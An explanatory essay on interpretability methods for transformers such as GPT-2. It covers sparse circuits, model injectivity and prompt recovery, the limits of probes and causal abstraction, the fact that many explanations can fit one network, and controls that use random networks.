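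To measure the benefit of sparsity, researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss.

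The quote circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so adding other tokens lowers the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as a flat one, and the full model, with no parts removed, did.

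Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match leading models.

Small circuits can also misrepresent how a model works. A replication on simple English stories, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same kind of search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

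In another test, the search used only sentences about a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. The replication also set removed parts to zero instead of their average values, and its author suspects this made the circuits less faithful.

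Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual MLP weights without first choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found the text where predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had rules that reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories. The figures were 1.5% for a dense version of the story model and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. GPT-2 is also an ordinary dense model, so its individual weights are probably about as hard to explain as Pythia's.

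Sparse circuits can help explain GPT-2 only if dense models use similar mechanisms. There is some evidence that they do, because dense models of similar ability made the same mistake as sparse models on long nested lists. However, a different mechanism could fail in the same way.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps called bridges that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and the bridges were trained to make the two models' activations interchangeable, so some transfer was to be expected. A stronger test would be to train a bridged sparse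 model for GPT-2 small and check whether its circuit for the Mary and John prompt uses the same steps that Wang and colleagues found by patching.

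## What theory says about inferring meaning from activations

Several mathematical results limit what researchers can conclude from GPT-2's activations, whichever method they use and even when a probe or circuit scores perfectly.

### Different prompts give different activations

Many steps in GPT-2 look as if they lose information. Layer normalisation gives practically the same output for a row and for its double, and attention averages many rows into one. One might therefore expect some pairs of prompts to end in the same final row. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. If a model's weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps, then with probability 1

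$$s \ne s' \implies r(s) \ne r(s')$$

for all prompts $s$ and $s'$ that fit in the context window, where $r(s)$ is the final vector at the last position. A map with this property is called injective.

To see why, let $d(\theta)$ be the squared distance between two different prompts' final vectors when the weights are $\theta$. GELU, softmax and normalisation are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so $d$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as $\sin x$ is zero only at isolated points. $d$ isn't zero everywhere, because some weights make a head copy the first differing token into the last row. Random weights therefore give $d = 0$ with probability 0. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

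The proof assumes exact real numbers and ordinary gradient descent, but computers round their numbers and developers usually train language models with Adam, so tests on finished models are useful. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on several models, including the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families, and found no pair with the same last-token vector at any layer. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and again found no matches.

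Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, tries vocabulary tokens until one reproduces the first row of the activation matrix, then does the same for each later row. A 14-token prompt takes at most about 704,000 tries, but using gradients to choose which tokens to try usually finds the right one much sooner. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 small's activations, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. It needs the rows at every position. The last row alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from that row to future work.

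The guarantee covers only activations that come from actual prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models aren't invertible for arbitrary inputs. A patched or steered activation may not correspond to any text.

Injectivity makes "the information is present" a very weak claim, even about a single row. If the last row after layer 6 identifies the whole prompt, it determines which name is repeated, whether the fifth word has an even number of letters, and whether the token numbers add up to a prime. A powerful enough decoder could recover the prompt and compute any of these. Barez and colleagues describe the rich catalogue of information that probing research found in activations between 2016 and 2019, but with no limit on the decoder, that catalogue could include every property of the text.

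Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information isn't the reason. This is right for an unlimited decoder, but the rest of the model may be unable to use everything such a decoder could recover. Two activations can differ by too little to affect later steps. For example, the number 3.0007 stores both a 3 and a 7, but a later step that rounds to two decimals loses the 7.

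### Later layers can't add information about the prompt

Probe accuracy often rises with depth, which makes it look as if later layers hold more information about the property. Let $T$ be the property, $X$ the prompt and $H_\ell$ the whole activation matrix after layer $\ell$. GPT-2 computes $H_\ell$ from $X$ alone, so the mutual information $I$, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, satisfies

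$$I(T; H_\ell) \le I(T; X).$$

This is the data-processing inequality, which Pimentel and colleagues brought into the debate about probes in 2020. It holds because anyone who has the prompt can run GPT-2, obtain the activations and apply the same decoder to them, so the activations can't support better guesses than the prompt does. Injectivity turns the inequality into an equality, so every layer's full matrix contains exactly as much information about the repeated name as the prompt does, which is 1 bit if the two names are equally likely.

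A single row, such as the last one, can still gain information from other rows through attention.

Since the full matrix never gains information, a rise in its accuracy curve must mean that the property is becoming easier to extract. Suppose a layer stores two numbers $a$ and $b$, each 1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether they are equal. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. If the next layer adds the product $ab$ as a third number, a linear probe gets all four right, but the mutual information is 1 bit in both layers, so it doesn't measure this improvement.

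Mutual information also doesn't measure what a model has learned. The words "Space Needle" determine the answer "Seattle", so the prompt already contains the information needed to identify the city, and so do the activations of an untrained network. To find out whether GPT-2 XL has learned the fact, researchers have to test how easily the city can be read from its activations and whether the model uses that information.

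### With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm fits

Experiments that change activations are supposed to avoid this problem by testing what information a model uses. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of such tests, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models.

The researcher starts with a proposed algorithm. For the Mary and John prompt, it could have one variable that records whether the names follow the pattern ABBA (Mary, John, John) or ABAB (Mary, John, Mary). An invertible function $\varphi$, the alignment map, translates an activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The researcher copies those coordinates from a run on an ABAB prompt into a run on an ABBA prompt, translates back with $\varphi^{-1}$, and runs the rest of the model. If the algorithm is right, the answer should change from "Mary" to "John".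 The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a test of this kind in which $\varphi$ can only rotate or reflect the activation space.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\varphi$ can be any invertible function, some map gives a perfect score for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

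- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

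The map in the proof, $\varphi$, works like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its prompt, and a single real number can encode any text, so $\varphi$ can write the whole prompt into every coordinate. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable, because the prompt determines the variable's value. After a swap, the coordinates hold codes for two different prompts. Because no ordinary text produces this combination, $\varphi^{-1}$ can map it to any unused activation. The proof uses one that makes the model give the required answer, so the map itself carries out the algorithm.

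In experiments, flexible maps also fitted networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on prompts like the one about Mary and John. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a nonlinear map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage of training, including on random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. The theorem doesn't cover random weights, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

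The nonlinear maps worked on new prompts with names seen in training, but scored low on prompts with unseen names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will generalise.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without such flexible maps, several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They chose a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including "$x$ or $y$, but not both" and "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$".

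They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that matched its activations. On average, 535.8 sets of labels fitted each circuit, giving about 45,500 explanations in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from just two candidate algorithms and looking for places where swapping activations had exactly the predicted effect. They found 159 such places, with at least one for each algorithm.

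Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Choosing the simplest didn't narrow them to one, because several were about equally simple.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so each explanation had to pass very few tests. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that richer tasks constrain them more. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run the same count on GPT-2 small, because its 144 attention heads can form about $2\times10^{43}$ sets.

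### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, some regions of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed the significance test by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a version of BERT that has random weights. Several directions in its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. The same could easily happen with GPT-2 small. Its 13 activation matrices have 9,984 columns in total, so at the usual 5% threshold about 500 would appear related to any property by chance.

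Correcting for the number of tests removes this error, but other false findings remain because random networks preserve much of their input. If every word gets its own random vector, the average of the vectors in a review still depends on which words the review contains, so a probe can learn that "terrible" indicates a negative review. Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers find plausible features for a similar reason.

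The paper therefore proposes running the same analysis on many random networks as well as on the real one. With $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained model's score, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The paper applied the test to three kinds of linear probe, using 100 random networks for each.

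| Property | Model | What was random | Layers that beat guessing | Layers that beat random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights | All | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | All weights | All | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | All weights except embeddings | All | Final layers, clearly |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment that the sentiment test was too small to detect. The probes had only 1,000 sentences, and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. In the geography test, Pythia's embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, so a probe on a late layer could score well mostly because of information already in the embeddings. In both tests, the useful measure is the improvement over the random network.

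The choice of control depends on the question. Randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the layers add anything to them, and randomising one block tests whether that block matters. Rotating the residual stream tests claims about individual columns. These controls take fairly little compute, since none requires training another language model and 20 random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

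### Explanations as estimates

A random network can expose a method that finds patterns everywhere, but it can't choose between two explanations that both fit the trained model. For this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The score of an explanation $e$ is then its average error over the questions $q$:

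$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

The problem is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest possible error. If several do, better statistics won't help choose between them, and the researcher should report them all.

The paper's smallest example is a network with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit can contain A, B or both, and any component left out is set to 0.

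| Question | Network | Only A | Only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with no changes | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Output when A is forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
| Output when B is forced to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring small circuits rules out the correct one and leaves the other two tied. Forcing the components to 1 identifies the correct circuit, which contains both components. Further tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a model like GPT-2, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the remaining candidates.

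A rival proposal, *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, also borrows from statistics but sets a weaker standard for explanations. It treats an explanation as a summary of a complicated function, much as an average summarises a list of numbers. This works for describing what a model does on ordinary inputs. But a claim that an attention head carries out a particular step also implies what would happen if someone changed the head, and a summary of ordinary behaviour can't test that.

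### What might rule out wrong explanations

Restricting the alignment map is the most direct answer to Sutter and colleagues. Their experiments partly support it, since the scores of linear maps roughly followed what the model could do. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task. They can also miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and probing researchers had never settled the same question about probes. I think linear maps are still the better default, as long as researchers present linearity as an assumption and don't take a failed linear search as proof that the model lacks the variable.

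Testing predictions on new inputs is a stronger check. The nonlinear maps failed this test as soon as the names changed, and it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how complex an explanation may be. But in the XOR network, the competing circuits gave the same output for every possible input, so only interventions could distinguish them. The best test of an explanation of GPT-2 would therefore combine new prompts with interventions that weren't used to find the explanation.

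Others would accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. If two explanations of GPT-2 agreed on every input and every intervention, choosing between them would hardly matter, but competing circuits usually don't agree that closely. In the example, someone who accepted "only A" would wrongly expect deleting A to stop the behaviour. GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John prompt has similar redundancy, since backup heads can take over from the name movers.
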